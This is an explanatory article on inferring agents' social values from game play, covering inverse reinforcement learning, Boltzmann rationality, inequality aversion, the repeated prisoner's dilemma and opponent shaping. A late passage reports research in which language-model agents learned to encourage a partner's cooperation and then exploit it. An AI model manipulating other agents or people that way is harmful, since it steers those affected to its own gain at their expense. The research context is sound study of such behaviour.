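# Inferring agents' social values from their play in economic games, and the limits of single-agent inverse reinforcement learning

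## Background: rewards, games and concern for others

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and its reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, by contrast starts with the rewards and searches for behaviour that earns as much of them as possible. Computer scientists developed IRL for a single agent in a fixed environment, such as a driver finding a route through a city. Economists have long studied people whose choices affect one another's earnings, and have asked how far they want money for themselves and how far they have social preferences, meaning a concern for what others receive. Both lines of work are relevant to inferring what players value from their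 moves in a game.

### One agent in a fixed environment

The basic model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for every step. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state.

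A taxi driver at a rank has a passenger for the station. The motorway leads straight there and carries a reward of −4, negative because the drive uses time and fuel. A side street carries a reward of −1 and leads to a junction, from which the last stretch to the station carries −2. With γ = 0.9, the side-street route has a total reward of −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, which is higher than −4, so the optimal policy is to take the side street. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the same kind of model for the roads around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states.

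An observer doing IRL sees the driver turn into the side street and has to infer the driver's rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, if the reward is zero for everything, the driver has no reason to prefer any route, so the zero reward is consistent with this route and every other. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin.

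Real drivers also make mistakes, and one wrong turn would rule out every reward function under which that turn is a mistake. Most later work therefore assumes noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: the agent picks better actions more often, but not always. If Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, then

P(a | s) = exp(k·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(k·Q(s, a′)),

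where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number k measures how precisely the agent chooses. (Most papers write β for it, a letter that economists also use for inequality aversion, so k stands in for it here.) For the taxi driver the gap between the two routes is 1.2. At k = 1 the driver takes the side street 77% of the time, at k = 5 almost always, and at k = 0 the choice is a coin toss.

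Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes this formula as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies the usual way of training language models on human comparisons of their answers. Pitis derives it from a few axioms, the central one being that the relative odds of two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. This axiom is reasonable for distinct actions but not for near-duplicates. Suppose someone can choose one selfish division of money or either of two generous divisions that differ by a cent, and values all three equally. Under the formula, this person chooses generously two thirds of the time. Removing one of the generous divisions lowers that share to half, even though the person's values are the same.

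The inferred reward also depends on where the model assumes noise enters people's choices. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The separate route gets half the traffic if drivers choose noisily at each junction, but a third if they choose noisily among whole routes. An observer who assumes the junction model and sees traffic split into even thirds will infer a dislike of the separate route that no driver has. In the Pittsburgh data, from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks, the choice of model made little practical difference. On held-out trips, the most likely route under the whole-route model overlapped with 78.8% of the distance actually driven, compared with 77.3% under the junction model and 72.4% when predicting the fastest route.

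### Why one agent's reward is already ambiguous

Even without the zero reward, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of changes to a reward function that never alter the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping, as these changes are called, assigns each state an arbitrary number Φ, its potential, and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step. Suppose the taxi driver's junction has a potential of −10 and the rank and station have a potential of 0. The reward for the side street becomes −1 − 9 = −10, and the reward for the last stretch becomes −2 + 10 = +8. The discounted total is still −10 + 0.9 × 8 = −2.8. The observer can now describe a driver who strongly dislikes the side street and enjoys leaving the junction, and this description fits every trip as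 well as the true one does. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no change preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that some ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows its k, the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and moving reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping that action's average the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on shaping to much more general state and action spaces.

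An observer learns less about the strength of a preference from a perfect chooser than from a noisy one. If the taxi driver always takes the side street, the observer learns only that the motorway is worth less than −2.8, so −3 and −300 fit equally well. If the driver takes the side street 77% of the time and k is 1, the gap in value between the two routes must be 1.2. The observer infers the strength of the preference from the frequency of mistakes, so the result depends heavily on having the right model of mistakes.

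This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the same behaviour is optimal under every remaining reward function, but it can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the city extends the side street directly to the station. Under the true rewards, the side street scores −1 and the motorway −4, so the driver still prefers the side street. Under the shaped rewards, the side street scores −10 and the motorway −4, so the observer wrongly predicts the motorway. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result, that if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, the inferred reward can be practically anything wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. When an agent interacts with other agents, a new partner changes its environment in this way.

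Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a worse difficulty. An observer has to infer both the reward and the agent's competence, the process that turns the reward into action, and cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. A driver who perfectly maximises one reward function takes the same roads as a driver who perfectly minimises its negative. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help. Neither, they argue, does preferring the simplest explanation, since some absurd explanations are among the simplest. The argument about simplicity depends on a "reasonable" way of measuring it, which nobody has precisely defined, but the basic impossibility does not. Someone who hands over money may be a generous person choosing well or a selfish person choosing badly, and an observer can tell which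 only by making an assumption about competence.

### Several agents

A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents. The next state depends on what all of them do, and each has its own reward function. Multi-agent IRL tries to infer all the reward functions together, whereas single-agent IRL treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment. This simplification is risky when the other agents respond and learn.

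What counts as sensible behaviour now depends on what everyone else is doing. Two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 3 and the one who waits gets 1; if both go or both wait, each gets 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Writing π_i for agent i's policy, π_−i for everyone else's, V_i for agent i's expected total reward and a star for the equilibrium policies, the condition is

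V_i(π_i*, π_−i*) ≥ V_i(π_i, π_−i*) for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i.

The bridge has three such equilibria. In two, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver goes three quarters of the time, which makes going and waiting each earn 0.75 on average.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought noisy choice into this picture. In a quantal response equilibrium each agent chooses better actions more often but not always, and "better" takes into account that the others are noisy as well. In its usual form, which Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use for Markov games, it is the Boltzmann rule with one substitution:

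π_i(a | s) = exp(k·Q̄_i(s, a)) / Σ exp(k·Q̄_i(s, a′)),

where Q̄_i is agent i's expected reward averaged over the other agents' policies. Every agent's formula contains the others' policies, so all the formulas have to hold at once. At the bridge with k = 1, each driver goes about 62% of the time. As k grows the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the quantal response equilibrium as unique for given rewards. If it were, the observer would not need to work out which equilibrium the players are in. It is unique in the bridge example when k = 1, but not when k = 2, where the drivers may each go about 66% of the time, or one may go 99% of the time and the other 12%. The concept's predictive power also depends on the noise that researchers assume. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that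 without further assumptions about the errors it can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game.

Players who are still learning may be in no equilibrium at all, and for them a weaker yardstick is useful. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned with the best single fixed action, holding the others' play as it was. Over rounds t = 1 to T, with u_i for agent i's payoff in a round, a_i^t for its action in round t and a_−i^t for everyone else's,

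Regret_i = max over a of Σ u_i(a, a_−i^t) − Σ u_i(a_i^t, a_−i^t).

Suppose that over four meetings at the bridge the other driver waits, waits, goes and waits, while ours goes, waits, waits and goes. Ours earns 3 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 7. Always going would have earned 9 and always waiting 1, so the regret is 9 − 7 = 2. This calculation holds the other driver's moves fixed, although a real driver who kept meeting someone who always goes might have started to wait more often.

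Other agents also create ambiguity. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, illustrate this with a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The observer sees the firm's response to its rival's average behaviour. If the rival is present half the time, a payoff of 2 without the rival and 0 with it looks the same as a flat payoff of 1. Seeing the firm face rivals with different habits removes this ambiguity in principle. A payoff is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would pin it down, and Liu and Lin show that rivals who enter 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time can meet the formal requirement. Meeting it does not mean that a realistic amount of data would be enough. On the 241 US airline routes where both American and Southwest appear, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the quarterly observations, so there was little chance to see what American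 does without it. Even the best-placed estimate of how the rival affects payoffs had an interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) accepts the ambiguity and computes the set of all reward functions that fit the observed equilibrium, rather than choosing one.

### Efficiency, equality and two ways to care about them

Two players can receive money in one of two splits, 6/0 or 2/2. These amounts are their material payoffs, which are distinct from how much each player values the whole outcome. Efficiency is the players' total payoff, which is 6 for the first split and 4 for the second. Equality is how evenly the payoffs are spread. One simple measure divides the gap between the payoffs by their total and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0 for the 6/0 split and 1 for the 2/2 split. The 6/0 split is more efficient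 but less equal, so someone who cares about others still has to decide whether to favor efficiency or equality.

The simplest way to write down concern for others is to add a share of the other person's payoff to one's own. With x for one's own payoff and y for the other's,

U = x + λ·y.

The altruism weight λ is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent who values both payoffs equally. At −1, the agent values the other's loss as much as its own gain. Villin and Dimitrakakis use this form, averaging over the other agents when there are several. They apply it to whatever each agent privately wants, which need not be money, and assume that agents know one another's wants. With two people, λ = 1 means maximising efficiency, and U does not depend on how evenly the money is divided.

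Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put inequality itself into the formula:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other person, and β how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At β = 1, they would throw a dollar away just to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a person who is behind will give up a dollar to reduce the other person's payoff by $1.25.

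How much a person values each split depends on whether they would receive the 6 or the 0. The table gives the value of both splits in the first case, then in the second.

| Chooser | Would receive the 6: value of 6/0 and 2/2 | Choice | Would receive the 0: value of 6/0 and 2/2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0) | 6 and 2 | 6/0 | 0 and 2 | 2/2 |
| Efficiency-seeking (λ = 1) | 6 and 4 | 6/0 | 6 and 4 | 6/0 |
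| Equality-seeking (α = 1, β = 0.8) | 1.2 and 2 | 2/2 | −6 and 2 | 2/2 |

One choice is not enough to tell these three people apart, because the selfish chooser makes the same choice as the efficiency-seeker from the better seat and the same choice as the equality-seeker from the worse seat. Seeing each person choose from both seats distinguishes all three, but it gives only ranges of parameter values. The selfish pattern fits any λ below 0.5, including spiteful values, and it also fits the Fehr-Schmidt formula with any β below two thirds and any permitted α.

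The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of seat. A Fehr-Schmidt agent who is ahead behaves exactly like an altruist with λ = β/(1 − β), while the same agent when behind behaves like a spiteful one with λ = −α/(1 + α). An observer who only sees this agent ahead will conclude that the agent is an altruist. No single λ can produce the equality-seeker's pair of choices, since taking 2/2 from the better seat requires λ above 2 and taking it from the worse seat requires λ below 0.5. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot produce the efficiency-seeker's choices, because nobody in that model gives up money to fall further behind.

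All this assumes that one person decides and the other only receives. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum to a responder, who can accept it or leave both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that across many experiments most offers lie between 40% and 50%, almost none fall below 20%, and responders often reject low ones. Their formula accounts for the rejections because a responder with α = 1 prefers nothing to less than a third of the sum. But an offer of 40% is ambiguous, since it might come from a proposer who likes equality or from a selfish one who expects a lower offer to be refused. Fehr and Schmidt also show that under some competitive conditions a single selfish player can lead a large number of strongly inequality-averse players to behave entirely selfishly. Can an observer then use play alone to distinguish selfish, efficiency-seeking and equality-seeking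 agents, when each is also responding to what the others do?

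## A repeated prisoner's dilemma read as if one player were alone

In this example, we know the reward of a player, A, and ask what an observer would infer from its moves. A plays the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

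A plays repeatedly with the same partner, B. A is selfish (λ = 0) and discounts future payoffs by γ = 0.9. B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying A's previous move. The table shows what A earns under three plans.

| A's plan | A's payoffs by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3 |
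| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 |

Even if A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it earns only 29.3. A therefore cooperates in every round, entirely for its own payoff.

### What two observers would infer

Suppose an observer watches a long run of mutual cooperation and treats each round as a separate choice. Cooperating gave A and B 3 each, while defecting would have given A 5 and B nothing. A's choice makes sense under the altruism formula only if 3 + 3λ ≥ 5, so λ must be at least 2/3, and under the Fehr-Schmidt formula only if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, so β must be at least 0.4. Either way, the observer concludes that a selfish player cares strongly about B.

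This short-sighted observer has in effect set γ to 0. For any other γ, the plan that comes closest to beating steady cooperation is alternation, which returns to its starting point every two rounds, so two rounds are enough for the comparison. Cooperating twice is worth (3 + 3λ)(1 + γ), and defecting then cooperating is worth 5 + 5λγ. Steady cooperation is best when

λ ≥ (2 − 3γ)/(3 − 2γ).

The bound is 2/3 at γ = 0, 1/4 at γ = 0.5, and −7/12 at γ = 0.9. The same moves can thus look like generosity or be almost uninformative, depending on how much A cares about later rounds.

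A better-informed observer knows that γ is 0.9 and that B plays tit-for-tat, and models B as a fixed part of the environment. This observer finds that A's behaviour is consistent with every λ above −7/12. An A with λ = −0.5 would give up one point to take three from B, but it cooperates as reliably as a selfish or altruistic A because B's retaliation outweighs what it would gain by defecting. The observer cannot detect inequality aversion either. Cooperation is already in A's selfish interest, and a dislike of unequal payoffs only makes defection less attractive, so every permitted α and β fits. The inferred range includes the true λ of 0, so the observer has made no error, but it cannot narrow the range further because B's strategy gives players with very different values the same reason to cooperate.

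Mistakes would help a little, as they did with the taxi driver. While B is cooperating, the best plan that starts with cooperation beats the best plan that starts with defection by 0.7 + 1.2λ. Under the Boltzmann rule with k = 1, a selfish A would then cooperate 67% of the time and an A with λ = 1 would cooperate 87% of the time. But a selfish A with k = 2.7 would also cooperate 87% of the time. In the round after a slip, when B is about to retaliate, this selfish A cooperates 99% of the time and the altruist 98%, so an observer would need to see hundreds of slips to tell them apart.

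### People in the same position

Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to the same incentive. Experimenters usually replace discounting with a fixed probability that the game continues, which acts like γ. Against tit-for-tat at these payoffs, a selfish player always cooperates if that probability is at least 2/3, alternates between defecting and cooperating if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always defects if it is below 1/4.

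Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had the same participants play one set of games with a high continuation probability (long games) and another with a low one (short games). Participants typically cooperated in the long games and defected in the short ones, regardless of which set came first. Someone who inferred values from each set separately would conclude that these people had become much more or much less altruistic within a single session. Habit also had a slight effect, as participants who moved from long games to short ones cooperated more at first than they did later. Even an observer who accounted for the incentives correctly could therefore mistake habit for altruism.

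In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested whether cooperation reflects altruism. Their subjects played a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with a passive partner. Giving in the dictator game correlated with cooperation in the repeated game when the payoffs ruled out any cooperative equilibrium, but not when cooperation was an equilibrium. Neither inequity aversion nor a concern for efficiency explained any of the common strategies better than money maximisation did. A selfish reason to cooperate seems to hide the differences in altruism that an observer would like to measure.

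Games with a known last round raise the same problem in another form. Selfish players who reason backwards from the end should defect throughout, but people often cooperate in the early rounds. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* gives two explanations. Some players may be altruists who value cooperation beyond its monetary payoff, while others may be building a reputation for cooperating to earn more in total. A reputation-builder must play like an altruist at least until near the end, so the early rounds are poor evidence of which type a player is.

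### The partner changes after fifty rounds

Now suppose B changes its rule after 50 rounds, from reciprocating to defecting whatever A does. A has no warning, so it cooperates in round 51 and earns 0. Tit-for-tat never answers cooperation with defection, so A concludes that B has changed. A then defects from round 52 to round 100, which earns 1 per round instead of 0, although its reward function is the same as before.

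An observer who assumes a stationary environment and fits the two periods separately will conclude that A's values have changed. Taken one round at a time, A's choices imply a λ of at least 2/3 before the switch and at most 1/4 afterwards, when A refuses to give up 1 point to give B 4. An observer who accounts for future rounds but still models B as tit-for-tat will infer that A has become strongly spiteful, because only a λ of about −0.84 or lower would make A keep defecting when one cooperative move would restore B's cooperation. Little in the record contradicts this conclusion. B's defections in rounds 51 and 52 break the tit-for-tat pattern, but from round 53 onwards B defects after A's defections, as tit-for-tat would.

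If the observer pools all 100 rounds and lets A's choice depend on B's last move, the fit looks excellent but is wrong. After the opening round, A cooperated in all 50 rounds that followed cooperation by B and defected in all 49 that followed a defection. Suppose the observer again takes rounds one at a time and assumes that A expects B to repeat its last move. No single λ can produce A's pattern, because cooperating with a cooperator requires a λ of at least 2/3 and defecting on a defector requires a λ of at most 1/4. The Fehr-Schmidt formula, however, reproduces all of these choices with any β of at least 0.4. A therefore appears to want equal outcomes and to accept either 3 each or 1 each to get them.

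The observer still misreads A when it accounts for future rounds. B follows tit-for-tat in all but two rounds of the pooled record, so it is reasonable to model B that way. Under that model, if A left mutual defection, it would get 0 against B's 5 for one round, and then both would return to cooperation. The Fehr-Schmidt value of leaving is 27 − 5α, compared with 10 for staying, so A's refusal to leave implies an α of at least 3.4. Again, no λ fits both halves of the pattern. The observer concludes that A is strongly averse to getting less than B, when in fact A has noticed that B no longer reciprocates and prefers a payoff of 1 to 0.

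Someone who knew about B's switch could combine the rounds before and after it to get a narrower range for λ than either set gives alone. The first 50 rounds imply a λ above −7/12, and the later ones imply a λ of at most 1/4. Some researchers deliberately vary the partner for this reason, as in the work on simulated agents discussed later.

### The partner inside the environment

All these errors come from the same place. From A's side, B's policy is part of the machinery that turns a move into its consequences. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game goes from state s to state s′ when A plays a and B plays b, and let π_B(b | s) be the probability that B plays b. The transition probabilities A faces are then

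P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_B(b | s)·T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over B's possible moves. A's expected reward for each move is an average over B's policy in the same way. If π_B changes, P changes with it, even though the rules of the game are the same.

This formula is also the basis for defending single-agent IRL. If π_B is fixed and known, P is an ordinary set of transition probabilities and A faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent learning algorithms suffice when the other agents are not learning. The same reduction works for inference. If B plays tit-for-tat, the observer only has to include A's last move in the state, because B's choice depends on that move and not on the round number. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads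 to Collusion*, give a version for noisy choice, in which a player with a definite belief about the others' stationary policies has a unique smoothed best response, found by solving a one-player problem with the Boltzmann rule.

A's behaviour depends on the policy A believes B is following, which may not be B's true policy. In round 51, A cooperated with a partner who had already become an unconditional defector. An observer who used B's true policy would take this as evidence of a λ of at least 1/4, although A was only acting on an outdated belief about B. Methods that assume the players are in equilibrium, the subject of the next section, avoid this difficulty by supposing that every player is right about the others. Experimenters can also script the partner, as in a cooking game discussed later, although the observed player may still be wrong about the script.

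When the game is read as a single-agent problem, an error about the partner is an error in the transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the observer's transition probabilities are wrong at all, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be even roughly right. This holds for the standard models of behaviour, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational choice, and the same is true of errors in the discount rate. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards may help. The altruism formula restricts it severely, and this does help here, since an observer who assumes γ = 0.85 instead of 0.9 moves the lower bound on λ only from −0.58 to −0.42. However, the restriction only works if the true reward belongs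 to the restricted set.

### Partners who learn

B's switch in round 51 was arbitrary, but a partner who learns will naturally change its policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how this can change the other agent's expected return even when that agent's own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish partners who do not adapt, adapt slowly, or change abruptly. Slow adaptation may be harder for an observer to handle than abrupt change, since there is no obvious round at which to divide the data.

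The observer also cannot treat the drift as random error that will average out. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that it comes from the structured learning of the other agents. B learns from what A does, so B's later behaviour depends on A's earlier behaviour. An observer who models B as a fixed partner plus noise will attribute some of that dependence to A's values.

The observed player may be learning as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning. The method groups consecutive stretches of behaviour into bundles, estimates one policy for each bundle, and looks for the reward that would have moved the agent from each policy to the next. It requires that the agent learns by small gradient steps (adjustments in whatever direction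 raises its expected reward fastest), that the observer knows the step size, and that the environment is fixed. Sivakumar and colleagues tested it on simple motion-planning problems, which meet this last condition. If the environment contains B, the method cannot show whether A's policy changed because A learned something about a stable world or because B changed. Applied to A's 100 rounds, it would treat the turn to defection as progress towards a goal A had all along.

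Selfish learners can also settle into behavior that looks considerate. In Wang and Wu's model, each player keeps its policy for a stretch of play, tests its beliefs about the others against what it saw, and replaces beliefs that fail. Players with low payoffs are also more likely to try new beliefs even when their current ones haven't failed. The single-agent reduction is exact within a stretch but fails from one stretch to the next. Wang and Wu applied the model to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, and proved that if the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, suitable learning settings lead to long-run outcomes in which even the worst-off firm earns more than in the ordinary competitive equilibrium. To an observer who looks at each round separately, the firms seem to hold back production for their rivals' sake, although no firm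 gives any weight to another's profit.

### Cooperating to change what the partner learns

A player who knows that its partner is learning has a further motive, which is to influence what the partner learns. Computer scientists call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential collaborator. It began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, whose method goes by the initials LOLA. Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, for example the probability of cooperating after each combination of last moves. A naive learner adjusts θ_A to raise its own expected return V_A(θ_A, θ_B), as though θ_B would stay where it is. A LOLA learner instead raises

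V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η·∂V_B/∂θ_B

is the step that B is about to take to improve its own return V_B, and η is the size of that step. Because V_B depends on θ_A, so does B's next step, and A can choose a policy that steers B in a direction A likes.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat and cooperated. Every learner was maximising its own return, and the pairs behaved differently because they learned differently. An observer who attributed their behaviour to different levels of altruism would be wrong about both pairs.

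Shaping can also look like a dislike of inequality. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied an ultimatum game in which the proposer offers either an even split of $10 or $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. A naive responder always learns to accept the $2, since $2 is better than nothing. But the proposer does better with even splits if the responder accepts unfair ones less than five eighths of the time. A LOLA responder that weights the proposer's learning heavily enough will, in some situations, lower its acceptance rate to steer the proposer toward even splits. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, refusing $2 out of $10 implies an α above 1/3, but this responder has an α of zero and refuses in order to get better offers later.

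More recent methods produce larger effects. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule, DUOS, to earn as much as possible over a long series of matches using only its own experience. Against a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To check whether DUOS's final strategy alone explained this, they replayed the matches with that strategy fixed from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, which shows that its high cooperation in the original matches depended on how DUOS had played before reaching its final strategy.

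Someone who saw only the final rounds would badly misjudge the naive learner, which cares only about its own return. At A's payoffs, an agent needs a λ of about 0.3 to cooperate in a single round with a partner who cooperates 16.4% of the time. DUOS's values are also hard to infer, because it exploits the naive learner but cooperates with a copy of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because in training against copies Lee and colleagues credited each player with the average of the two players' returns, which gave each a direct stake in the other's success.

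Language models can do the same. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round. When one was a shaper, it earned 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10. The shaper's cooperation started high, fell sharply, levelled off for a while at a rate that kept the partner cooperating, and then declined further. Its cooperation fell more slowly against partners that were initially less cooperative, apparently because they needed more encouragement before it could exploit them. An observer who sampled the middle of training would therefore find the shaper kindest to the partners that had started out least cooperative. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a newer method that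 works with more than two agents and with continuous choices, so shapers may also appear outside simple two-move games.

### Choices that would tell the types apart

A single round against a partner whose move is already settled removes these complications, because A has no future cooperation to protect and cannot influence the partner's behavior. Suppose that A plays once against someone it knows will cooperate and once against someone else it knows will defect.

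| A's reward | Against a sure cooperator | Against a sure defector |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 1/4 (includes selfish and spiteful) | Defects | Defects |
| λ between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defects | Cooperates |
| λ above 2/3 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Inequality-averse, β below 0.4 | Defects | Defects |
| Inequality-averse, β above 0.4 | Cooperates | Defects |

A's choice against a partner who is sure to defect separates altruists from people who dislike inequality. If A cooperates with a defector, A loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, which is worthwhile for anyone with a λ of at least 1/4. But it leaves A with 0 and the partner with 5, which an inequality-averse player will never choose over 1 each. If A cooperates with a cooperator, A loses 2 points and the partner gains 3, so cooperating takes more altruism. This is why, in the second row, a moderate altruist defects on the cooperative partner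 and helps the uncooperative one.

Two choices still don't fully identify A's values. A selfish player, a spiteful one and one with a mild dislike of being ahead all defect both times, and neither choice gives any information about the size of α. Telling these players apart requires other payoffs, including some in which A can give up some of its own payoff to reduce a partner's lead.

The test also depends on A knowing what the partner will do. The equality-seeker from the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.8, might play a single round with a stranger who cooperates with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p − 5(1 − p) and defecting is worth 1 whatever the stranger does, so the equality-seeker cooperates only if p is at least 75%. If it expects 70% of strangers to cooperate, it will defect, and an observer who does not know about that expectation will probably call it selfish.

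## Recovering payoffs by assuming the players are in equilibrium

Row and Column each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Row gets 4 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails and 0 if they differ. Column gets 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Both players are selfish, so Row wants to match and Column wants to differ. Either player could exploit the other's choice if it were predictable, so both randomize in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

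Suppose Column plays heads with probability q. Row then expects 4q from heads and 1 − q from tails, and will mix only if the two are equal, so q is 20%. If Row plays heads with probability p, Column expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails, which are equal when p is 50%. Column's own payoffs are symmetric between heads and tails, but Column favours tails because Row can win more on heads.

A single-agent observer sees Row tossing a fair coin and Column choosing tails four times as often as heads. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log odds of choosing tails equal k times the difference in value between tails and heads, so the observer infers that Column values tails more by (ln 4)/k, or about 1.39/k. In fact Column has no such preference, because both choices earn 0.5 on average. If Row's prize for matching on heads fell from 4 to 1, Column would start playing heads half the time, but an observer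 who thought Column preferred tails would still expect heads only 20% of the time.

With the altruism formula, the same error leads to a wrong conclusion about social preferences. Row earns 2 on average when Column plays heads and 0.5 when Column plays tails, so Column's favourite move, tails, lowers Row's average payoff by 1.5. At k = 1, the observer explains Column's preference for tails with a λ of −0.92, which makes a selfish player look strongly spiteful.

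The remedy is to look for rewards under which both players' policies together form an equilibrium. Row is willing to mix when Column plays heads 20% of the time, so Row's gain from matching on heads must be four times its gain from matching on tails. Column is willing to mix against a fair coin, so its two gains from mismatching must be equal. Each player's frequencies therefore carry information about the other's rewards. If the observer knows the money payoffs and only the altruism weights are unknown, the two conditions become

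λ_Column = (2p − 1)/(5p − 1) and λ_Row = (1 − 5q)/(1 − 2q).

At p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, both weights are zero, which is correct. Without the money payoffs, we can infer much less. Row's gains could be 4 and 1, 400 and 100, or both zero. They could even be −4 and −1, in which case Row would want to mismatch.

### From regret to adversarial training

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) called this the inverse equilibrium problem in *Computational Rationalization*. They replaced optimality with a finer kind of regret than the fixed-action regret defined earlier. This regret is what a player would gain by switching to action y every time it was about to play x. When no player can gain from such a switch, the players are in a correlated equilibrium, which is looser than a Nash equilibrium because the players' moves may depend on a shared signal. For example, a traffic light at the one-lane bridge would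 produce a correlated equilibrium. Each driver goes half the time, they never collide, and neither gains by disobeying the light.

Since the observer does not know the rewards, Waugh and colleagues required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every reward function in a given class. Each function in the class is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. Many predictions usually meet this requirement, so the researchers chose the most random one, which limits the worst-case prediction error. To apply the result to a new game, they had to assume that the same features matter there and that weights giving low regret in the old game also give low regret in the new one.

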